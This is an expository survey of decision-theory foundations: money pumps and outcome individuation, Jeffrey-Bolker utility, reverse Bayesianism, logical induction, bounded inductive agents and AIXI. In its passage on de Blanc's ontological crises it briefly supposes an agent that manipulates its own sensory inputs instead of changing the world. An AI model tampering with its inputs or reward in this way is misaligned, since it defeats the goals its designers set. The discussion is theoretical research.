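The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the money pump against incomplete preferences both assume an agent that already has a list of outcomes. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. Nobody has a list of such descriptions, because people can describe the same event in more or less detail, can't follow its consequences to the end, and sometimes discover possibilities they hadn't considered.

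A money pump argument requires a fixed list of outcomes because it shows a loss only if the agent ends up with the same outcome it started with, minus some money. The fruit lover in the introduction makes three trades and ends up with the original banana and three cents less. But if the fruit lover regards a banana won back by trading as different from one they never gave up, they spent the three cents on a different outcome, and the argument hasn't shown a loss.

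### Outcomes as detailed as whole histories

The axioms don't limit how much detail an outcome may contain, so each outcome can be a complete history of trades and payments. A fruit lover who assigns a utility of 1 to the history with all three trades and 0 to every other history has no circular preferences and gets exactly what they want from the trader. In 2021, the research group AI Impacts made a similar point about airline passengers, who end a round trip at home with less money but don't feel exploited.

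Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, applied this reasoning to any behaviour whatever. Take any policy, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far. Define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 under *U* at every step, and any policy that departs from it scores less, so the policy maximizes *U*. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is an expected utility maximizer, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A. Nobody can money-pump either in any meaningful sense, because neither seems to want anything.

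Shah was criticizing the argument from coherence to AI risk. If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, then we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do from knowing that it will look like an expected utility maximizer. It might not pursue goals at all. He agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent robot that only twitches, but this follows from what people choose to build rather than from any coherence theorem. He also expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

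The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains an agent whose preferences between gambles we know, but someone who only sees which history the agent brings about doesn't know those preferences. The axioms can rule out more if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment. However, snapshots leave out much of what people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise, and we have no guarantee that an AI system's utility function would be limited to them. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post replying to Shah, concluded that he was broadly right but that the issue was more complex than he had made it out to be.

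Restoring the pump requires a rule for which differences between outcomes count. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes are different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, under which two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He applies it to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. They could deny that this is a cycle, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson lets them care about cowardice, but not about the alternative as such. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome is then the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward. If they also prefer mountaineering to staying at home without being a coward,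 they have a real cycle, and the pump works.

This replaces one assumption with another. The money pump was supposed to show that some preferences are irrational because of their structure alone, and now it also depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about. That may be acceptable in a theory of rationality, but it is much less useful for predicting AI systems. Training might produce a system that cares about distinctions Broome and Gustafsson would reject, and that system would lose nothing by the standard of its own preferences.

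### Preferences between propositions

Another approach does without basic outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had the idea, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms in the 1960s. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains its appeal with an example from Leonard Savage, whose theory derives probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. Savage counts a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome. But a swimmer may get cramp and even drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these are.

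In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent has preferences between propositions, such as "I swim with friends", and every proposition has both a probability μ and a utility *U*. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ can't both be true, and *A* is the proposition that one of them is, then

*U*(*A*) = [μ(*A*₁)*U*(*A*₁) + μ(*A*₂)*U*(*A*₂)] / [μ(*A*₁) + μ(*A*₂)].

Suppose there is an 18 percent chance of a swim without cramp, worth 10, and a 2 percent chance of a swim with cramp, worth −10. The swim is then worth their weighted average, (1.8 − 0.2)/0.2 = 8. The −10 is itself an average over drowning and not drowning. Each of those values is also an average, and so on without end, because Bolker assumes that every proposition splits into more specific ones.

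The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms:

- Averaging: if *A* and *B* can't both be true and the agent prefers *A* to *B*, then "*A* or *B*" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between *A* and *B*, it is also indifferent between each of them and "*A* or *B*".
- Impartiality: this concerns a test of whether two equally good, incompatible propositions *A* and *B* are equally probable. Take a third proposition *C* that is incompatible with both and not equally good. If the agent is indifferent between "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*", then *A* and *B* are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same answer for every such *C*.

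Bolker proved that preferences of this kind always fit some probability and utility that obey the averaging formula. He didn't need the independence axiom or the artificial gambles in other theories. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) point out in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* that Savage's agent has to rank even an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. Jeffrey's agent can leave anything it considers impossible out of its ranking and, unlike Savage's, can assign probabilities to its own actions.

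Without a fixed set of outcomes, an agent's preferences no longer always determine unique probabilities. Suppose an agent gives sun and no sun a probability of 1/2 each, with utilities of 1 and −1. If we multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + *U*/2, where *U* is its utility, and divide its utility by the same number, sun has a probability of 3/4 and a utility of 2/3, and no sun has a probability of 1/4 and a utility of −2. As long as every proposition's original utility is above −2, the two descriptions give exactly the same preferences, so even someone who knew all of the agent's preferences couldn't tell whether it thought sun likely. Broome notes that the probabilities become unique again if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

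This looseness affects other theorems. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if every person's preferences and society's preferences all fit expected utility theory, and society never goes against a unanimous preference, then society's utility is the sum of the individual utilities. Broome proved this in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, but only with two strong extra assumptions: that everyone's utility is unbounded in both directions, and that for any proposition there is another that one person finds equally good and everyone else finds neutral. He also gives counterexamples showing that the theorem can fail without such assumptions.

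Money pump arguments have not been carried over in the same way. A reader of Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein's post asked how cyclic preferences that a trader could exploit would appear in the framework. The respondent cited Broome's paper, because combining several people's preferences can produce cycles, but could not name any work on the subject outside that setting.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses the theory to argue against the view that a rational agent's utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 if it pushes a button on any day and −10 if it never does. A program that reads a complete history will eventually find the push if there is one. If there isn't, the program keeps reading forever and never returns −10, so no program computes this utility function.

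Jeffrey's agent only needs a probability that it will ever push the button, so it doesn't have to evaluate complete histories. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent chance of never pushing, a 45 percent chance of pushing on the first day, 22.5 percent on the second, and so on. It can easily compute that its expected utility is 8 at first, about 6.4 after a day without a push, and about 3.8 after two.

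A review below Demski's post objects that this depends on convenient probabilities. Suppose the agent picks a computer program at random and pushes the button when the program halts. Anyone can compute the chance of a push on a given day, but no algorithm can compute the chance that the agent ever pushes the button, which is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. Demski's preferred version lets an agent update its expectations in any way that isn't too easy to exploit. He grants that such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while still expecting to push it.

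### Discovering new outcomes

Jeffrey's agent still needs all of its propositions from the start. Columbus could plan for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add this new possibility, because evidence only removes possibilities, and one with probability zero stays at zero. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, provide axioms for when the set of possibilities grows.

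Each possible state of the world is defined by the consequence that each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If it discovers a third act instead, each old state splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states.

The agent maximizes expected utility before and after the discovery. When the discovery is a new consequence, two axioms connect the two stages. The first keeps the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old consequences unchanged. The second, awareness consistency, keeps the ranking of two acts unchanged if both give the same result in each new state. Karni and Vierø prove that such an agent extends its old utility function to the new consequence and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old states.

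Suppose a forecaster gives cold rain a probability of 0.4, cold snow 0.1, and all the other weather they have thought of 0.5 (adapted from Mahtani 2020, *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*). Then they realize it might be misty. If they give mist 0.2, the other probabilities shrink to 0.32, 0.08 and 0.4, and cold rain is still four times as likely as cold snow. The theorem doesn't determine how much probability mist should get.

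Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't generally require keeping these ratios, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Someone who sees a light in a colleague's office at midnight might think she is far more likely to be working late than to be at home. If it then occurs to them that the cleaners come at night, the ratio should shift toward her being at home. Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to pairs of propositions for which the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant, meaning that it either excludes both propositions or, if the agent supposes it to be true, leaves their old ratio unchanged.

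Mahtani describes two cases that are problems even for the restricted rule. In one, a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower, and assigns a probability of 0.5 each to Bob and the landlord. The guest then realizes that there might be a second tenant. The guest would naturally lower the probabilities for Bob and the landlord equally, say to 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 for a second tenant. This raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 0.5 to 0.6.

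In the other, someone waiting for a coin toss believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then realizes that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails should both stay at 0.5, and only the lion should lose probability. The two cases have the same initial probabilities and the same logical structure, so no purely formal rule gives the right answer in both. The restricted rule gives an acceptable answer about the singer, but it keeps heads and the lion equally likely, which makes tails more likely than heads. Steele and Stefánsson didn't design it for cases where a new possibility falls under one old description (tails) but not another (lion).

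The coin example also shows that awareness consistency is the axiom that causes the problem. Before the discovery, a dollar bet on heads and a dollar bet on the lion were equally good. Afterwards the bet on heads is better, although both bets pay nothing if Stonehenge comes up. Awareness consistency forbids this change. Karni and Vierø's proof is still valid, but a sensible person can violate this premise.

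Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes even towards possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that these attitudes determine how their probabilities should change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing the process into two steps, in which the agent first revises what it is aware of and then extends its beliefs. He argues that we need a theory of the first step before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

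A Dutch book argument doesn't settle the dispute. Philosophers have several arguments, some of them pragmatic, for how beliefs should respond to evidence. But Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that they have no satisfactory account of how beliefs should respond to new possibilities. The forecaster example shows why betting arguments are hard to extend. Before thinking of mist, the forecaster would pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if any weather on their list occurs. A trader who knows about mist can sell them this ticket, mention mist, and buy the ticket back for 80 cents. The forecaster has followed reverse Bayesianism exactly and has lost 20 cents whatever the weather.

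By Gustafsson's standard, this loss doesn't show irrationality, because the trader knew something the forecaster didn't. A trader could also exploit someone whose ratios change, but only by knowing in advance which way they would move. Nobody can design bets around a possibility that neither side has thought of. Gustafsson's money pumps don't help either, because his agents' preferences stay the same throughout.

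### When the old outcomes disappear

Karni and Vierø's agent can keep its old utility function because the old consequences still exist after the discovery. But when an agent adopts a better theory of the world, those consequences may not exist in it. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it is no longer clear what its utility function applies to. An agent could avoid this problem by caring only about its sensory inputs, which stay the same in any theory, but it might then manipulate those inputs instead of changing the world.

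De Blanc's solution maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applies the old utility function. A second map goes from the old model to the new one. He chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, both in the effects of the agent's actions and in the agent's observations.

In his test, the agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares but actually has five. The best map from ten runs matches the old ends with the new ends and divides the middle square about equally between the two old inner squares, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. If its goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, and it is much less clear that the programmer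 would have wanted that.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and is impractical for large ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes instead that programmers write specifications that will match the right objects in whatever model the agent learns. This requires assumptions about the environment. The review below Demski's post says that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is at best a hint of a solution, because nobody has specified what language the propositions are in or how an agent should update their values.

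Bolker's theorem is the only result here that fully re-derives expected utility, and it does not yield unique probabilities. When outcomes are whole histories, every agent counts as maximizing expected utility, so the conclusion holds but does not constrain behaviour. The money pump argument then works only with an added rule about which differences between histories count. For newly discovered outcomes, Karni and Vierø's result depends on a consistency axiom that reasonable people sometimes violate. For outcomes that disappear, de Blanc proposes a method but does not prove a theorem.

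## Probability without logical omniscience

The agents discussed so far could have gaps in their preferences or discover new possibilities, but they knew every logical consequence of what they believed. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Probability theory builds it in by requiring that if *A* implies *B*, then *A* can't be more probable than *B*, even if no one has noticed the implication.

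Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, its probability must be 0. Someone without a computer would sensibly say 10 percent, which the theory forbids. Bayes' theorem covers how to learn from observations, such as seeing how a coin landed. But finding the digit takes only calculation, which the theorem assumes the agent has already finished.

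The Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s, has the same consequence. Suppose Alice gives the claim a probability of 10 percent. She should then be willing to pay or accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookie computes the digit. If it isn't a 7, he sells her the ticket and she loses 10 cents. If it is, he buys the ticket from her and she loses 90 cents. Her loss is certain in the sense the argument requires, because the digits of π don't depend on how the world turns out. The bookie can do this with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and with any statement that someone can prove or refute. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe.

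Gustafsson wouldn't count this as evidence of irrationality, because the bookie knows more than Alice. But if we excuse every loss to someone who knows more logic, we need another way to tell which losses show irrationality. We might count only the Dutch books that someone with limited computing power could find. That would exclude the Dutch book against Alice on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, where one of buying or selling the ticket is sure to lose money, but no bookie could work out which.

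### Early attempts

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed requiring *A* to be no more probable than *B* only once the agent has proved that *A* implies *B*. Alice can then keep her 10 percent until she does the calculation. But this weaker requirement gives no guidance before a proof, so someone could give the 10¹⁰⁰th digit a 99 percent chance of being a 7, for no reason, without breaking any rule.

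A puzzle about evidence led Daniel Garber to the problem in 1983. Astronomers had long known about a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the drift, physicists counted it as strong evidence for his theory. A perfect Bayesian couldn't have reacted that way, because it would have known from the start what the theory implied. Garber treated "the theory implies the observation" as a basic sentence with its own probability, so an agent could be unsure of it and later learn it. But his agent still had to know the whole logic of "and", "or" and "not", and the probabilities it gave the new sentences could be almost unrelated to which implications actually hold. Eells found flaws in both Hacking's and Garber's proposals.

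Haim Gaifman had taken a different approach in 1964. He assigned probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, including those about every number, and worked out when such probabilities are consistent. He kept the assumption of logical omniscience, so his theory describes the probabilities an agent with unlimited time to think should end up with, but not how a limited agent should reach them.

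### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues recast the Dutch book as a market in which trading never ends. A share in a sentence of a formal language pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the agent sets a price *Pₙ*(φ) for each sentence φ, at which it must both buy and sell shares. This price serves as its probability for φ.

In "Logical Induction", proofs arrive slowly from a deductive process, a program that extends a finite list of established sentences every day. The paper's standard example lists, on day *n*, every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

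A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to that day. It must be *efficiently computable*, meaning that its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make it jump from buying to selling.

A trader's profit is hard to measure because many shares never pay out. An assignment of true and false to all sentences is *plausible* on a given day if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence established by that day true. A trader's cash and shares have a definite value under each plausible assignment. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently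 computable trader exploit the market, and an agent whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. A proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are worthless under the plausible assignments that make the sentence false. From day 10 on, each share is worth a dollar under every plausible assignment, so the trader is ahead by $15 on day 30 and by $500 on day 1,000. It never risked more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so these prices violate the criterion. At a price of 90 cents the agent would still lose 10 cents a day, so the price has to converge to a dollar to meet the criterion.

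The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books because it considers only efficient traders and allows any loss that eventually stops. Alice may lose money on the 87,653rd digit and the next thousand, provided that no efficient trader can keep winning money from her forever while risking only a limited amount.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct first solves an easier problem, setting prices that a single trader can't exploit when the agent can see the trader's strategy in advance. Any set of prices can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the adjustment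 leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm looks for fractional prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2⁻*ⁿ* dollars on day *n*, whatever the truth turns out to be. The trader's total gains therefore stay below a dollar.

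The continuity condition matters for sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Over a sequence of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents.

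The algorithm next combines all the efficient traders into one. It lists them and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could cost more than the copy has left under some plausible assignment. The copy of the *k*th trader with a budget of *b* dollars enters the mixture with weight 2^(−*k*−*b*), and only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the mixture can't lose more than that. The prices keep the mixture from gaining more than $1. One copy's gains, multiplied by its weight, therefore can't exceed $3. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, the weight is 1/2,048 and the limit is $6,144. Every trader that risks only a limited amount has a limit on its gains, which is all the criterion requires.

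A market with two traders of equal weight shows how trading corrects a bad price. The traders bet on successive remote digits of π, and the deductive process settles each digit before the next bet. At a price of *p*, the first trader buys 0.1 − *p* shares of "this digit is a 7" (a negative number means selling), and the second buys 0.5 − *p*. The price is 30 cents, where their orders cancel. The second trader then pays 6 cents for a fifth of a share, which returns 2 cents on average because about one digit in ten is a 7. At a loss of 4 cents per bet, a budget of $1 lasts for about 25 bets. As the second trader runs out of money, its orders shrink and the price falls towards 10 cents, where the first trader stops trading. By then the first trader has made about a dollar and has no further profit to expect.

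### Which ideal properties return

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of this kind. They designed their own theory to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and proved that ten more follow. Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any market without the property.

If the price of a sentence kept swinging below 40 cents and back above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents on each swing. Every price therefore converges. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, because some trader could keep profiting from any lasting violation. This recovers logical omniscience, but only in the limit.

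An agent could get much of the way to coherence in the limit by pricing every sentence at zero and raising the price to a dollar when a proof arrives. A logical inductor also learns to give theorems high prices before they are proved. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once, and take vastly longer on each new input. The sentence "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but the only proof may be to run the program, which could take until long after day *n*. The inductor's price for the *n*th sentence *on day n* still converges to a dollar. Otherwise a trader could forever keep buying whenever the price was below, say, 95 cents, and make at least 5 cents each time a proof arrived. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy,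 who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Levine suggests using such prices to predict what another program will do before anyone has a proof.

The inductor also handles patterns that are only statistical. If no efficient method, even one that can use the market's prices, predicts remote digits of π better than chance, then the price of "this digit is a 7" converges to 10 cents for digits too remote to have been computed yet. Alice's answer was therefore right under this condition, which the theorem has to assume because nobody has proved that the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense.

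A weaker form of calibration still holds. Among the claims that a logical inductor prices at about 80 cents, the share that turn out to be true converges to 80 percent, provided that the share converges, which it may not. Suppose a single remote digit decides the truth of the next billion sentences. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each of them, but if they all turn out to be true, the agent will look badly calibrated.

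The agent also trusts its later beliefs. Its price for a sentence today approaches what it expects the price to be at a later date. Roughly,

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

which means that if the agent supposes that it will later give φ a probability above *p*, it already gives φ a probability of at least about *p*. The exact theorem uses a blurred version of "above *p*", because an agent shouldn't trust its later self about sentences that refer to that self's own prices. A consistent formal system can't have the same general trust in its own proofs, because of Löb's theorem, which will matter again for programs that cooperate.

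For sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and a dollar. If the price sank to zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when it costs 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it costs 25, and so on. It would risk a dollar in total and collect ever more shares that might each be worth a dollar. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is one such sentence. A logical inductor comes to expect that no proof up to any length it can compute will contain a contradiction, but it never becomes certain that no proof of any length does.

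### The price

All of these guarantees concern the long run. An agent could set every price to zero on day 23 and still be a logical inductor if it behaved well on the other days. So Alice can't use the theory to decide what to say about the 87,653rd digit today.

There is also no program that can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. If there were, we could test whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. If the sentence is a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below a dollar, so we would eventually find that it misses the deadline for some small margin. But such a test is impossible, because no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic.

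The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds prices by brute force and can be slow to learn from traders far down the list. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, the limit on gains is nearly 10³¹ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but impractical, and add that it does not make decisions, even about which sentences are worth thinking about.

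### Why no computable probabilities are coherent from the start

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no algorithm can have coherent probabilities on the first day if its language includes arithmetic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic that could express scientific hypotheses and that a machine could use, and the paper tests several sets of requirements for such a system.

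The strictest version comes from Gaifman and Marc Snir, who in 1982 gave every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. No program can compute such probabilities, and no formula of arithmetic can even define them. If one could, "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

Requiring a probability of 1 only for theorems doesn't help if we keep a condition from Gaifman's 1964 paper, which sets the probability that *some* number has a property equal to the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that one of the first *n* numbers has it. Peano arithmetic already settles the simplest sentences correctly, and Gaifman's condition extends this to sentences with any number of layers of "some" and "every". Every truth of arithmetic then gets a probability of 1, and Tarski's theorem applies again. A logical inductor avoids this by violating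 the condition. In the limit, it assigns a probability of 1, for each length, to the claim that no proof of that length contains a contradiction, but a probability below 1 to the claim that this holds for all lengths.

The weakest requirements drop Gaifman's condition. They require that theorems of Peano arithmetic have probability 1, and that if the axioms prove two sentences can't both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. Mercier and colleagues show that some assignments of probabilities meeting these requirements are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that converges to the right value, though we may never be able to tell how close a guess is. But none are computable in the ordinary sense, and no program can even approach all the probabilities in such an assignment steadily from below, or all of them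 from above. If a program could compute them, we could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and declare each one true or false, always keeping the joint probability of our declarations above zero. This procedure would settle every question of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

This excludes a single function that is both computable and coherent, but not a computable sequence of functions that becomes coherent in the limit. Logical induction, which Mercier and colleagues do not discuss, is such a sequence. On any day the algorithm gives a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences, and so to infinitely many theorems. Its limiting prices are computable in the limit, but the new theorem shows that they can't be computable outright.

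Mercier and colleagues consider probabilities that are only computable in the limit useless for finite beings, since a guess may be far off at any point and nothing indicates when it has become good. Logical induction partly answers this, because its prices for many sentences become accurate long before the proofs arrive, but it still gives no way to tell when a price has become accurate. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, for instance only that an agent which has learned *A* and that *A* implies *B* be certain of *B*, which is close to what Garber asked for in 1983.

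### From beliefs to decisions

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain why it doesn't work to have a logical inductor act by choosing the option with the highest expected utility according to its prices. The problem, which Garrabrant had identified, is that the agent needs prices for what would happen if it took options that it doesn't take, and it never gets experience that would test those prices. Choosing at random now and then would fix this, but they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomize.

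They illustrate the need for a new theory with two choices. In the first, one option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. Standard decision theory only prescribes computing the digit, but the sensible choice is the 0.6. In the second, option *a*₀ pays 1/2, and option *a*₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀ and 0 otherwise. Omniscience leads to a contradiction here, because an agent that knew which option it would choose would prefer the other one.

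Their agent faces an endless series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it picks an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward in every round. None of them has to be a correct model of the environment. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
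- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the tests must justify rejecting it. Over those tests, the total of rewards minus promises has to fall without limit.

Suppose that in round *t* the agent can either bet on the 2^*t*-th binary digit of π or take a sure payment *xₜ*. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises *xₜ*. It is never wrong, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *xₜ*. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis also passes its tests. So do hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimates must be at least 1/2 in the limit. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards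 on average, the agent has to earn at least the larger of 1/2 and *xₜ*. To do so, it must almost always take the bet when *xₜ* is below 1/2 and the payment when *xₜ* is above 1/2. By similar reasoning, the agent almost always chooses *a*₀ in the paradoxical case.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner pays its bid, decides what the agent does, and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*ti*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *t*. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so none is shut out forever, but the total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so it doesn't inflate the estimates in the long run.

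The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. The same amount is not enough, unless from some point on the agent never faces a real choice with an estimate below the maximum reward. In the long run, its average reward is at least what any efficiently identifiable series of options guarantees, so nobody can keep extracting money from it when it has the option to decline. As with logical induction, this protection holds only in the limit. The agent also considers only the reward in the current round, so it never gives up reward now to get more later.

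The folk theorem concerns two of these agents playing a repeated game. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. By the theorem, for any mix of outcomes that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents converges to a mix as close to it as we like. Conversely, if the agents' hypotheses include the simplest fixed rules, neither agent's long-run average can fall below what it can guarantee itself.

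Steady cooperation is therefore possible, even though the agents don't care about future rounds. Learning methods that minimize regret always converge to defection here, because they compare each reward with the reward the other option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion uses only the rewards the agent received. But the theorem also allows a mix of 99 percent mutual defection and 1 percent mutual cooperation, which gives each agent an average reward of 0.303. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that two such agents will cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also guarantee the coherence that logical inductors have.

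## Ideal Bayesian agents that are part of their environment

The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues can learn without a correct model of their environment. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent in AI theory, needs one. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as a Bayesian agent that starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior weight for an environment ν is

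2^(−*K*(ν)),

where *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' theorem and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

If the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition called realizability, AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Its total prediction loss exceeds that of an observer who knew the environment from the start by at most *K*(ν) bits, however long it runs. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, a Bayesian without realizability can still predict almost as well as any hypothesis on its list, but the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all require realizability. The guarantee for predictions also requires that the hypotheses can be listed. *Universality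 of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a set of hypotheses, too large to list, for which every Bayesian mixture accumulates extra loss relative to the best hypothesis at a constant rate, although another kind of predictor does not.

AIXI can't satisfy realizability in a world that contains it. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computable environment contains it or another agent like it.

### A grain of truth

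Game theorists had faced the same problem earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game, have a prior over each other's strategies, and always choose a best response to their current beliefs. They proved that if each prior gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy.

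In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, the payoffs are 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.3 for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for their victim. Suppose Alice and Bob consider only strategies that cooperate until some round *t*, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why each player's best response is also in this class. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, Alice's best plan is to cooperate until she expects Bob to defect soon. That plan is in the class, so Bob's prior covers it, and Alice's prior covers Bob's best plan for the same reason. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

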